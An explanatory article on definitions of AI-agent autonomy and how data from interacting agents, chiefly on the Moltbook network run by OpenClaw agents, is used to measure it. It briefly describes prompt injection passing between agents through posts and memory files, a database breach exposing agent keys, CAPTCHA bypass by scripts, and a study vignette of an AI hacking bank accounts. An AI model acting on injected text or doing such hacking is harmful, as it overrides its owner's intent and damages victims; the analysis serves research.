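# What autonomy means for AI agents, and how data from interacting agents is used to study it

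## AI agents, the records they leave, and Moltbook

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop, so that it can take actions as well as produce text. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent can open files, send messages, run programs and browse the web, then use the results to decide what to do next. It may continue like this for days, with nobody watching each step. People call such agents autonomous but mean different things by the word. In the plainest sense, an agent's autonomy is the degree to which it acts without human direction or oversight. Since early 2026, large numbers of agents have also been reading and answering one another in public, and researchers have used records of those exchanges to try to work out how much of the behaviour comes from the agents and how much from the people behind them.

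### One waking cycle

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent framework that people can use to run a personal assistant on a home computer. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released it in November 2025. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes its three components. The gateway is a program that stays running and carries out the agent's actions. Skills are text files that each explain how to do one kind of task. The heartbeat is a timer that goes off every 30 minutes by default.

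The language model does nothing between heartbeats and retains nothing, so any information about its owner or its past has to be in the text that the gateway sends it. When the timer goes off, the gateway collects several configuration files from the owner's disk. SOUL.md describes the agent's personality, AGENTS.md sets out its working rules, and USER.md describes its owner. MEMORY.md holds notes from earlier sessions, though usually not a full history, which would be too long for the model to process at once. HEARTBEAT.md is a checklist of recurring jobs. The owner or a platform writes most of this material, and the agent adds to some of it, mainly the memory notes.

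The model reads the files and produces a reply. If the reply contains a tool call (a structured request for an action, such as fetching a web page), the gateway carries it out, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model. This loop continues until the model replies without a tool call.

Suppose the checklist includes an instruction to fetch a second checklist from the server of Moltbook, a social network for agents, and follow it if half an hour has passed since the last visit. The model requests the file and the gateway fetches it. Following the second checklist, the model requests the latest posts and writes a comment on one about agents forgetting things between sessions. The gateway sends the comment to Moltbook with a secret key that identifies the agent. The model then records the time of the visit, perhaps adds a line to its memory file, and requests nothing more,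 so the agent is idle until the next heartbeat.

No person took part in that cycle, but people had written most of its instructions, and the owner could have started an identical one at any time by typing a message.

### What changes when agents answer one another

If other agents wrote the posts in that feed, one agent's output has become another's input. The posts arrive in the same stream of text as the owner's rules, and nothing reliably stops the model from acting on a post as if it were a rule. This means instructions can travel from agent to agent, with outcomes that "no single human directly controls" (10a Labs, a security firm, in *When Agents Talk*, 2026). Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* relays a warning from the security company Palo Alto Networks that harmless-looking fragments can sit in an agent's memory files and later combine into a working instruction.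 The cause of a post may therefore be something the agent read days earlier.

Interaction of this sort leaves four main kinds of record.

| Record | Who holds it | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public posts | The platform, and anyone who copies them | Text, account name, forum, time, vote totals, replies | Prompts, configuration files, and whatever the agent read without answering |
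| Tool calls | The owner's machine, the company serving the model, and in part the service that receives the call | Each action, with its inputs, result and time | The reason for the action, and anything the owner did by other means |
| Full transcripts with reasoning | The owner and the company serving the model, if they keep them | Prompts, loaded files, the model's written reasoning, its actions | The other agents' transcripts, and any computation that the written reasoning does not reflect |
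| Experiment logs | The researchers who ran the experiment | Every agent's instructions and messages, and the conditions the researchers set | Real owners, real stakes, and strangers with aims of their own |

Public posts are the easiest records for outside researchers to get, but they carry the least information about what caused an agent's behavior. The dataset used in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is typical. It contains titles, text, account names, forums, upvotes, times, nested replies and short profiles. It lacks the agents' configuration files because, as *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) points out, those files are stored on the owner's installation and nobody can reach them from Moltbook.

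Even the public record is incomplete. Zerhoudi and colleagues retrieved 25,786 of the 99,463 comments listed on one Moltbook post. A later crawl, described in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), reconstructed discussions by requesting 100 comments at a time and missed only parts of some very large ones.

Experiment logs have the opposite fault. In a 2023 study, researchers at Stanford and Google placed 25 agents in a simulated town and could inspect everything the agents received, but they had also supplied the goals, the memory and the social setting. Zerhoudi and colleagues observe that such environments are built to bring out social behaviour, so it is risky to assume that agents would behave the same way on an open site.

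### Moltbook

The largest public collection of conversations between AI agents comes from Moltbook, which the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened on 28 January 2026. According to Platformer, he told his OpenClaw agent about his idea for a site like Reddit where only agents could post, and with its help he soon had a working prototype. Schlicht says he wrote none of the code. Agents post in topic forums called submolts, comment, vote on one another's posts and collect a reputation score called karma. People can read the site but are officially barred from writing on it.

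Joining Moltbook takes a few minutes. The home page, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, gives the owner a one-line instruction to pass to the agent, which is to read Moltbook's skill.md file and follow it. According to a copy of that file on Playbooks, a directory of agent skills, the agent sends a name and a short description to the server and gets back a secret key, a claim link and a verification code. It passes the link to its owner, who posts a message on X to prove ownership. The agent then adds Moltbook to its heartbeat checklist.

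The instructions strongly encourage agents to participate. The copy on ClawHub, another skill directory, lists reminders to check the feed, engage with other "moltys" and post "when you have something to share". It recommends that agents without a heartbeat visit now and then, or "when your human asks", so the platform's own file allows for owners prompting their agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 41 archived snapshots of the instruction files and found that every posting example used the "general" forum, where 63.4% of all posts ended up. They also report that the suggested interval between visits changed from about four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February.

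When an agent is told to post but given little direction about what, the model's training largely determines the subject. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, told Fortune (2026) that models have learned Reddit and science fiction about AI very well, so an agent sent to Moltbook will produce something like a Reddit comment with AI tropes. Much of the early content fits that description. Agents discussed their own consciousness and founded a lobster-themed religion.

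Moltbook appeared to grow very fast. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports more than 150,000 registered agents within 72 hours and nearly 43,000 posts a day by 31 January. Platformer reported that five days after Schlicht began work, the site claimed 1.5 million agents, which had posted a little over 124,000 times in total. That is about one post for every twelve accounts, which was a reason to doubt the 1.5 million figure.

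### The breach and the missing people

The explanation came from a security failure. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud-security company Wiz, describes how the company's researchers browsed the site as ordinary visitors and within minutes found a database key in the web page's code. Such a key is harmless if the database has rules about which records each visitor may see or change, but Moltbook's had none. Anyone could read the secret keys of all 1.5 million agents, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. The database listed about 17,000 human owners, one for every 88 agents.

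Anyone could also rewrite posts, and the researchers altered one to prove it. Moltbook closed the last security hole at 01:00 UTC on 1 February, about three hours after the first report. The site then went offline for about 44 hours, by Li's account, and came back on 3 February with every key reset, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Outsiders could have changed any post, vote or karma score from the days before the repair, when Moltbook became famous. Later analysis seems unlikely to remove that doubt.

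The ratio doesn't establish Wiz's conclusion that the network was largely people operating fleets of bots. It is an average over registrations, and the site had no limit on registering, so one short script could have added a million accounts that never posted or commented. De Marzo and colleagues found only about 185,000 agents that posted or commented in the first eight months. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 106,916 linked X accounts in the profiles they had collected by early March. All but eight of these accounts were linked to just one agent each, and the researchers concluded that there were no bot farms.

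That goes too far the other way. By their own figures, 71.1% of those X accounts had a default picture and no biography, and the median account had no followers. This is what one would expect if some people had opened accounts in bulk, or if many owners had opened one just to pass verification. In data from the first two weeks, Li found that four Moltbook accounts had produced 32% of all comments, with timing coordinated to under a second. Nobody has a good count of the people behind the agents that posted.

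### How people could post as agents

A post reaches Moltbook's server as a web request containing a key and some text. The server can check the key, but nothing in the request shows whether a model or a person wrote the text, and Wiz found no other mechanism for telling the two apart. An owner could therefore use the agent's key to post directly, and until the repair, anyone else could do the same with a stolen key.

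The most common route probably needs no technical skill, because the owner can tell the agent what to post. In Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, the blogger Scott Alexander supposes that prompts range from "Post about whatever you want", through a suggested topic, to text for the agent to copy verbatim. He doubts that verbatim text accounts for everything, because comments arrived too fast for people to be typing them all, and because his own agent wrote comments much like the rest when he asked it to take part. This is reasonable evidence that models wrote much of Moltbook, but weaker evidence about who decided what they would write. The speed also doesn't rule out scripts, since 10a Labs traced two spam campaigns that peaked at around 5,000 posts in one minute.

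In February Moltbook introduced a reversed CAPTCHA, a puzzle in garbled text that a language model can solve faster than a person. 10a Labs report that people could get past it by hand, or by giving the puzzle to a model, and then post through a script.

### Moltbook since the launch

Meta announced on 10 March 2026 that it was buying Moltbook. The founders, Schlicht and Ben Parr, were to join Meta's Superintelligence Labs (Sobhan, 2026, *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents*). The site is still running, with far fewer participants. De Marzo and colleagues followed it until 6 October and collected 4.19 million posts and 19.6 million comments. The number of weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch and then fell more than tenfold. At the end of the period the site was still getting about 10,000 new posts a day, but only a few tens of new active agents.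 *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), which compares the site with Reddit, also found that activity surged in the second week and then declined.

The site's count of registered agents kept rising anyway. In June it listed about 2.9 million agents, of which roughly 207,000 had a verified human owner.

This history affects how far the research generalises. Li covers fourteen days, 10a Labs seventeen, and Zerhoudi and colleagues forty, all starting from the launch, when the platform was changing its rules every week or so and drawing press attention. Their findings may hold for the smaller, quieter Moltbook of the autumn, but data from the first weeks cannot show whether they do.

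### The attribution problem

The comment about forgetting between sessions could have had several origins. The agent may have produced it on an unattended heartbeat, with nothing in its files about the subject. Its owner may have just typed "say something about memory". The platform's checklist may have prompted the agent to comment on whatever was at the top of the feed. Another agent's post above it may have supplied the idea and much of the wording. In every case, Moltbook stores the same text under the same name. Attribution means deciding which of these origins an action had, and any method that uses interaction data to measure autonomy has to address it somehow.

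Most posts will have had several origins at once, so they can't simply be sorted into the four categories. An owner who described an agent as a brooding philosopher in SOUL.md in January has contributed to every brooding post it writes in March, even if no one has intervened since. 10a Labs gives the owner's contribution great weight and calls the agents closer to "directed personas" than to independent actors. Li counts an agent as autonomous if it appears to post on its own schedule, whatever its files contain.

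Asking an agent whether its posts are sincere or imitation doesn't help much. When Alexander asked his, it answered that they were probably a mixture, and he writes in Astral Codex Ten that nobody knows how to interpret that answer either.

The Network Contagion Research Institute, which studies how content spreads online, examined about 47,000 posts from the first three days and called attribution on Moltbook "fundamentally ambiguous". Li quotes this verdict but thinks it is premature, and argues that the right signals can separate the sources. With public data, such signals have to come mostly from outside the post's wording. Two candidates are the time the post appeared and a dated change in the instruction files.

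## What people mean by an agent's autonomy

A timestamp or a dated change to an instruction file can help to show that an agent is autonomous under some current definitions, but under others no record of posts could show whether it is. Researchers disagreed about the word long before language models. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) collects seven definitions of an agent from computer science, including two from the late 1990s that conflict. Franklin and Graesser required an autonomous agent to act "in pursuit of its own agenda". Wooldridge also required autonomous action, but to meet the agent's "design objectives". An agent that runs its owner's errands all night meets Wooldridge's definition but arguably not Franklin and Graesser's.

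### Acting without people

Most recent definitions of an agent's autonomy concern human involvement. They differ over whether autonomy depends on the agent's design, its abilities or the situation in which it is used.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers have designed it to operate without its user. Developers can choose this separately from the agent's capabilities and environment, so a very capable agent that must check with its user before each action has little autonomy. The paper describes five levels of autonomy based on the role that remains for the user, and illustrates them with a single request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

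| Level | User's role | How the request goes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms or summarises a page when asked. |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent share a plan and divide the tasks. The user can take over the agent's part at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks for preferences and feedback. The user can request changes but may have no way to take over. |
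| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and comes back only for a password, a failure it cannot get past, or sign-off on a consequential action. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report. The user can read its logs and switch it off, and can do nothing else. |

The user can be another agent. Feng and colleagues count whoever issues the initial request as the user, so when a chatbot passes a medical question to a specialist agent, the chatbot is the specialist's user. An agent could therefore run for weeks with no human involved and still have low autonomy if another agent approves everything it does.

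In February 2026 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published the working paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*. According to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, the paper defines autonomy as a system's capacity to act without direct human involvement, and describes four levels of "action autonomy". At the lowest level, the system makes recommendations and a human decides whether to act on them. At the next, it acts once a human approves. At medium autonomy it acts unless a human stops it, and at high autonomy it acts with no human involvement. These levels fit Feng and colleagues' definition better than the OECD's own, because they describe an arrangement between a system and the people around it, which somebody could change in a settings menu.

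Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also treat autonomy as a capacity, the capacity to act without external direction or control, but they make it one of four dimensions of an agent. The others are efficacy (how much the agent can affect its environment, and how much that environment matters), goal complexity and generality. Their six levels of autonomy adapt the Society of Automotive Engineers' levels for self-driving cars. At A.0 the system can do only what its principal, the person or people directing it, tells it to do. At A.3 it handles most tasks alone but needs input on critical decisions. At A.4 it handles everything alone in certain circumstances, and at A.5 it does so without oversight or control. They put both AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at A.3. The two systems differ on every other dimension, which is a fair reason to describe agents by more than their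 autonomy.

*Agentic profiles for effective AI governance*, published in *Nature* in August 2026, makes autonomy one of four dimensions for describing AI agents. Another is goal complexity, and the ability to generate one's own goals appears only at the top of that scale, so an agent could apparently reach autonomy level A.5 without ever setting itself a goal. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) also makes autonomy, the capacity to operate without external guidance, one of five dimensions of "agenticness".

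Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, determined jointly by the model, the user and the product. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the product asks the user to approve each action by default, the user can turn those requests off, and the model sometimes stops to ask a question when it could have continued. A change in any of these changes the agent's autonomy, even if the model stays the same.

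This is probably closest to how owners run agents. It also means that a finding about one deployment may not apply to another that uses the same model. Anthropic offers no formal definition, but informally describes a highly autonomous agent as one that has little or no human involvement and makes its own decisions about what to do and how. An agent can meet either condition without the other.

### Control, competence and goals

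*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013), which is about robots and military systems, traces much of the confusion about autonomy to two everyday senses of the word. The first is self-sufficiency, the ability to take care of oneself, as when a person who can live independently is called *autonome* in French. The second is self-directedness, or freedom from outside control, as in an autonomous region.

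Self-sufficiency, the ability to act without help, doesn't guarantee the freedom to do so, or vice versa. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more on their own than they were allowed to. Because a failure would have cost so much, a sizeable team of engineers micromanaged them. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite mistake, over-trust, is giving a machine more freedom than its competence warrants. They add that self-sufficiency depends on the situation. For example, a household thermostat works well indoors but would fail outdoors in Antarctica.

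The freedom that NASA withheld from the rovers is latitude, meaning how much a machine may do before a person must approve or step in. Choosing one's own goals is different from latitude. In 2003, Michael Luck and his colleagues called it the defining characteristic of autonomy, and an absolute one that did not depend on how independent an agent was of others. Later researchers disagree about how to classify this idea. Bradshaw and colleagues think it reflects a belief in autonomy as self-sufficiency, whereas Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, place it under self-directedness. It doesn't fit well under either, since a machine can be competent and free from control while working only toward goals that somebody gave it.

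Goal generation is also the highest level of a three-level scale that Zeigler proposed in 1990. Systems at the first level achieve set objectives, those at the second adapt to changes in their environment, and those at the third develop their own objectives. In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) adopt this scale and use "fully autonomous" only for third-level systems without responsible human oversight. They argue that nobody should build such systems.

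Any such criterion is difficult to apply because it has to settle what counts as a new goal. Solving a problem involves finding and starting on sub-goals, and *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper on how agency relates to intelligence, points out that a user may be unable to specify these in advance. If sub-goals count, the criterion excludes very little, since almost every agent that can plan generates them. Counting only ultimate goals may exclude everything, because a language model's ultimate goals presumably come from its training and instructions, and Adewumi and colleagues note that genes and environment condition people's goals too. A usable criterion would have to be somewhere between the two, for example by asking whether an agent takes up a project that nothing in its instructions implies, but nobody has said exactly which goals should count.

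Carro and Lagnado tested how much these differences matter to ordinary people. Roughly 160 participants read one of three stories in which an AI hacks bank accounts, and rated from 0 to 100 how much the AI and its human user had caused the losses. When the user chose both the goal (making money) and the means (hacking), the AI's average rating was 62 and the human's was 82. When the user chose only the goal and the AI chose the means, the AI's was 80 and the human's was 51. When the AI chose both, the AI's was 78 and the human's was 48, which was not significantly different from the second story.

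Participants seemed to care a good deal about who chose the means and hardly at all about who chose the goal. But the means was also the crime, and in the second story the user had asked for something innocent. Participants may therefore have been judging who did wrong, and the experiment can't separate that from a judgement about autonomy.

### Who keeps the authority

In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) offers a theory, without experiments, in which an agent is autonomous when nobody holds a mandate over it. A mandate is a record of what the agent may do on somebody's behalf, which that person created and can revoke. An agent that has one is "delegated", however long it runs unattended. Neither the agent's competence nor the origin of its goals affects whether it is autonomous.

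On Ferreira's view, a self-driving car is delegated rather than autonomous, because its owner sets the destination and can override the trip. An agent that learns a game by playing against itself is autonomous. An agent can also be autonomous with goals that somebody else wrote, as long as that person kept no authority over how it pursues them. Ferreira treats ownership separately, since an owner may be able to shut an agent down without having any mandate over what it does.

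The definition is clear and useful for deciding who is responsible for an agent's actions, but it doesn't help much in interpreting behaviour. If an owner permanently gave up the right to direct an agent, the agent would immediately become autonomous under this definition, even though its next post might be exactly the same as it would have been otherwise.

Ferreira uses a different word, "proactive", for what an observer might hope to detect. Behaviour is proactive when the agent's own assessment of the situation led to it and no current instruction prompted it. An action that follows a timer can still be proactive if the timer only wakes the agent to assess the situation, but it is merely triggered if the timer produces it directly, as a thermostat's threshold does.

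### Philosophical senses

Philosophers have mostly asked what makes a person's choices their own. Adewumi and colleagues summarise three answers, drawing on Formosa and Christman. On a procedural account, people are autonomous when they act on desires that they want to have, whatever those desires are. A smoker who wishes not to want cigarettes is therefore not acting autonomously when they light one. Substantive accounts add that the action must come from the right values or valid norms, which leaves open which values are right. One example is Kant's view that being autonomous means acting on universal moral principles and not on desire. Relational accounts treat autonomy as something that exists within a person's relationships and dependence on others.

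Procedural autonomy is hard to apply to an agent because it requires an attitude toward one's own desires. An agent can write that it endorses its personality file, but the file itself may have led it to write that. The relational view is more interesting for agents that talk to one another. Most engineering definitions, and the formal measures of self-determination, treat outside influence as reducing autonomy. On a relational account, an agent that changes its mind after reading another's argument has not necessarily lost autonomy, since autonomous people often do the same. The account would still need a way to distinguish persuasion from prompt injection, in which an agent follows text in a post as if it were an instruction.

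### Agency, automation and intelligence

Agency is the capacity to act in pursuit of goals. Feng and colleagues distinguish it from autonomy with two hypothetical agents. The first has only a calculator, but it runs continuously in the background and processes many calculations without supervision, so it has high autonomy and little agency. The second has a browser and many other tools but keeps asking its user for feedback, so it has more agency and less autonomy.

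According to PPC Land, the OECD defines agency as independent goal formulation, long-term reasoning and strategic adaptation, so a thermostat can operate independently without having agency. Luck and colleagues thus call the ability to form goals autonomy, the OECD calls it agency, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call it goal complexity. Some disputes about whether an agent is autonomous probably result from this difference in terminology.

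Automation is the use of a machine to do a task in place of a person, even if the machine has nothing to decide. A script that publishes the same advertisement every minute is fully automated, and scripts like this may be behind the spam campaigns 10a Labs found on Moltbook. Such a script can also run unattended for months, so a definition of autonomy based only on human absence would make it highly autonomous. People who reject that conclusion usually require an autonomous system to have some discretion as well. Adewumi and colleagues cite Shrestha's distinction, in which an autonomous AI makes decisions by itself and learns from its environment, while an automated one is a product of design or coding. They also cite work on vehicles by Fernández Llorca and Gómez, who treat "autonomous" as the highest level of automation rather than as a different kind of thing.

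Intelligence is easier to distinguish from autonomy. A chatbot that proves a difficult theorem and then waits for the next question is intelligent but has very little autonomy, and the reverse is true of the advertising script. The two may still have a common history, as *Agency in Humans and AI* argues that the advantages of agency for learning and problem-solving were a key driver of intelligence in nature. This would explain why people expect an intelligent system to be autonomous.

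### One agent under each conception

Suppose an OpenClaw agent on Moltbook runs every four hours. Its owner wrote its personality file in January, told it to take part in the site, and has not messaged it since. Each time it runs, the model reads the feed and picks some posts to answer, with no instructions in its files about which to choose.

| Conception | Is this agent autonomous? | What an observer would need |
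|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues: designed to operate without its user | Largely. It needs nobody, but its owner can still step in | Its permission settings, and a test of when it asks for help |
| OECD: capacity to act without direct human involvement | Yes, at the medium or high level | Evidence that no person acted between waking and posting, and whether anyone could have stopped it |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: capacity to act without external direction or control | Mostly, at about A.4 | The range of tasks it handles alone, and what its owner does in unusual cases |
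| Anthropic: a characteristic of the deployment | Yes, in this deployment | Transcripts, product settings and the owner's habits |
| Bradshaw and colleagues: self-directedness | To a large degree, while the owner leaves it alone | The limits that the owner and the platform impose |
| Bradshaw and colleagues: self-sufficiency | For writing comments, yes; otherwise unknown | How it copes when something breaks, such as an expired key |
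| Luck and colleagues: generates its own goals | Only if choosing a post counts as forming a goal | A goal that no file, prompt or earlier post supplied |
| Ferreira: nobody holds a mandate | No | Whether anyone can still revoke its authority |
| Procedural | Nothing here shows it | Some attitude toward its own goals that its instructions did not produce |
| Substantive | Depends on its values | A moral judgement as well as data |
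| Relational | Possibly | Its dealings with its owner and other agents, and how it depends on them |

The first two rows are less certain than they look. At Feng and colleagues' fifth level, an agent requires no user involvement and provides no means for it beyond an off-switch. This agent meets the first condition but not the second, because its owner could still message it. It isn't a typical fourth-level agent either, since it never stops for approval. The OECD's levels raise a similar problem. An agent that acts unless a person stops it has medium autonomy, and one that acts with no human involvement has high autonomy, but the two look the same while the owner is asleep. The definitions need to specify whether they are about what people could do or what they actually do, because this changes how to classify an agent whose owner has lost interest.

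Feng and colleagues suggest measuring their version of autonomy with what they call an assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If it falls below a chosen success rate, a standby user becomes a little more involved in each further round until it passes, and the amount of help it needed determines its level. This is a sensible test of how much an agent needs people, but the result depends on the agent's capability, which the definition was meant to exclude. A weak agent that its developers designed to run alone would fail the early rounds and be rated level 1 or 2, while a strong one might be rated level 5 even though its product normally has it ask permission.

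Ferreira's distinction about timers is more useful than Ferreira's definition of autonomy for deciding whether an agent picks its posts "unprompted". A comment is proactive if the heartbeat only wakes the model, and the model could read the feed and decide to write nothing. If the checklist contained the line "comment on the top post", the comment would be close to a triggered one. Both agents might publish the same words at the same time, so a researcher would need the owner's files or a log of when the agent woke, read and stayed silent to tell them apart, and Moltbook's public record contains neither.

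Other agents also make autonomy harder to judge. If a post in the feed asks for help and the agent gives it, the poster looks like a user in Feng and colleagues' sense because it made a request, so its involvement ought to count against the agent's autonomy. Ferreira would treat the post as more evidence for the agent to weigh rather than as an instruction, because its writer has no authority over the agent.

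Public interaction data is therefore much more relevant to some definitions in the table than to others. Posts at steady four-hour intervals are some evidence that a timer, rather than the owner, started each session, which is relevant to every definition based on human absence. They can't show that the owner didn't edit the files between sessions. Applying Luck and colleagues' criterion requires evidence about what the instructions contained and what happens when they change. Posting times and wording are irrelevant to Ferreira's definition.

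### Whether one scale can hold all this

Laws and policies mostly treat autonomy as a scalar, a quantity with a single value. *Mind the Gap* (Jego, 2026) surveyed eleven regulatory instruments and industry frameworks, including the EU AI Act and guidance from the US standards agency NIST, and found that legal definitions consistently treat autonomy this way. Engineers have ranked machines this way for decades. *INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025) dates the first "levels of automation" to factory floors in the 1950s and acknowledges that such levels have helped people compare systems and plan their development.

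An ordinal scale must put any two agents in order, though its steps needn't be equal. Bradshaw and colleagues object that levels of autonomy often fail to do this, because one machine can be low on self-sufficiency and high on self-directedness in the same situation. They also quote a US Defense Science Board report that recommended abandoning the debate over levels, because a mission consists of many functions, some running at the same time, and the work in each can be divided differently between human and computer at any moment. The Moltbook agent is a simple case where the division also varies by function. It chooses posts alone, follows its owner's file on tone, and depends entirely on the platform for what it reads.

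Feng and colleagues give the calculator agent as an example of high autonomy, but on a literal reading of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale it belongs at A.1, "restricted autonomy". They describe A.1 as the ability to carry out a single automated task, with everything else under direct oversight. They don't seem to apply this wording literally, since they rate AlphaGo, which also does one thing, at A.3. The problem is that the step from A.1 to A.2 changes both the number of tasks and the kind of supervision, and an agent can differ in one without differing in the other.

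Averaging doesn't solve this. Suppose each agent gets two marks out of five, one for how little it needs people and one for how far it sets its own goals. The Moltbook agent might get 5 and 1. A research assistant that proposes its own projects but waits for approval at every step might get 1 and 5. An agent can reasonably be called more autonomous than another if it scores at least as high on both marks and higher on one. Neither agent does here, so combining the marks into a single score requires choosing weights, and none of the definitions includes any. Anthropic's researchers had Claude use general judgement to rate the autonomy of individual actions from 1 to 10, and they say the scores are better for comparing actions than for interpreting any one of them. Routine system checks on a heartbeat were among the highest rated, at 8.0. That makes much more sense if the score mainly reflects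 the absence of people than if it reflects how much there was to decide.

Porter and colleagues replace the single number with INSYTE, which rates a system from 0 to 5 on each of eight dimensions, allowing 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, different profiles. Only two dimensions, intervention and oversight, concern independence from human control. Having both makes it possible to distinguish an owner who steps in from one who watches. The other six dimensions cover how loosely people specified the system, how it adapts, what it can do and where it operates. None covers where an agent's goals came from, so even this scheme would not capture what Luck and colleagues meant by autonomy.

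A scale of autonomy can still work if it measures only one thing. Feng and colleagues' user roles are a reasonable ordering of how much an agent requires of its user, but not of autonomy in general. By that measure, the Moltbook agent is more autonomous than a coding agent that asks before every command. But it may not have more autonomy over its goals, since the coding agent could have more say over its own plan. If both agents have owners who can withdraw their mandates, neither is autonomous at all under Ferreira's definition.

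## Measuring autonomy from agents' code and usage logs

Researchers have tried to measure autonomy from agents' source code and usage logs. The source code contains many of an agent's settings, and the company that serves the model has logs of what the agent did and how people responded. Moltbook's public record doesn't contain an agent's settings or show how often a person steps in.

### Reading the code

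In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) rate an agent by reading its orchestration code, without running it. This code is the software around the language model that controls what the model receives, which tools it can use and what happens to its replies. They want to measure "decision autonomy", a system's ability to implement decisions without human oversight. They divide this into impact (what the agent could do, and where) and oversight (how people can direct or watch it), and rate five attributes at three levels each.

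They tried the method on AutoGen, an open-source framework for building systems of one or more agents. Much of the work is finding particular settings in the code, such as AutoGen's setting for human input, which has three values. ALWAYS makes the agent ask for input after every step, TERMINATE lets a person decide when it should stop, and NEVER means it doesn't wait for anyone. Three researchers rated ten applications built on AutoGen and agreed on a final rating for each. The table gives the number of applications at each level in brackets.

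| Attribute | Lowest autonomy | Middle | Highest autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions (impact) | Conversation only (0) | Specific tools that the developer set up (2) | Can run any code (8) |
| Environment (impact) | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power (1) | A container that isolates the agent from the machine it runs on (2) | The internet and the local machine (7) |
| Orchestration (oversight) | Fixed sequence of steps (2) | Flexible, with a maximum number of rounds (5) | No maximum (3) |
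| Human in the loop (oversight) | Always consults the user (2) | Consults the user about when to stop (1) | Never consults the user (7) |
| Observability (oversight) | Dashboard or explanations for users (5) | Logs only (5) | No logs (0) |

The raters agreed fairly well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was weakest on actions, at 0.30. This may be partly due to how kappa is calculated. When eight of ten applications belong at the same level, raters often agree by chance, so a few disagreements lower kappa sharply. But actions were also hard to rate from AutoGen's settings alone, since developers can add their own tools or a second framework.

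Human involvement was probably harder to rate than its kappa of 0.65 suggests. Two of the applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, each have one sub-agent that needs a person and others that run without one. The scoring rules put mixed cases at the middle level, yet Dream Team's final rating was the highest level and GraphRAG's was the lowest. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click, a question that three levels are too few to settle.

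I would expect many readers to object to the impact half of the scheme, because it counts power as autonomy.

The 2025 scheme rates an agent that can run code on the local machine higher than one in a container, even if both run unattended for equally long. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would call that a difference in efficacy. Stein, one of the scheme's two lead authors, has since moved closer to their view. In *How are AI agents used?* (2026), Stein classified 177,436 publicly available agent tools and found that tools for taking action, such as editing files or sending emails, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads between November 2024 and February 2026. Downloads stood in for use because agents' calls to the tools couldn't be observed. Stein treats the rise as a larger "action space" and holds that autonomy depends on how people configure an agent, not on its tools. On the 2025 scheme, the same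 rise looks like increasing autonomy.

When people can adjust an agent's autonomy, its code shows the available settings and the default, but not what a particular user chose. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software around language models, describes autonomy as a setting that people can adjust for each task, tool and company policy. Several of the ten AutoGen applications are platforms on which users build agents with different degrees of autonomy.

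Inspecting code takes few resources, avoids the risk of running a dangerous agent, and can cover many projects. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) examined the code of 157 open-source agent projects for a broader set of features, including approval and sandboxing. But code can't show how an agent adapts to its user or how its actions change the environment it later responds to. Cihon and colleagues also leave out goal-setting and interaction between agents, which they think need other measures. These omissions would matter a great deal on Moltbook. OpenClaw agents share most of their code, so an agent whose owner dictates every post could get the same rating as one whose owner has forgotten about it.

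### Two samples of real use

With usage logs, researchers can in principle distinguish those two owners. The largest published attempt, Anthropic's February 2026 study, combines two samples because neither was enough alone.

The first sample contains 998,481 tool calls drawn at random from the company's public API, the service through which customers' software sends requests to Claude. It covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic could not reliably link one request to the next, so the researchers analysed each call separately, along with the instructions and conversation that came with it. Sampling calls also gives more weight to agents that make many of them. An agent that edits 500 files is 500 times as likely to appear as one that sends a single email, which may be one reason software engineering made up nearly half the sample.

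The second sample comes from Claude Code, a single product that people use overwhelmingly for programming. Anthropic could follow whole sessions there and see when users approved actions or interrupted the agent. The measures of time, approval and interruption all come from Claude Code, while the autonomy and risk scores come from the API, so no agent in the study has both kinds of measurement.

### How long a turn lasts

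A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is cut off by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and this barely changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

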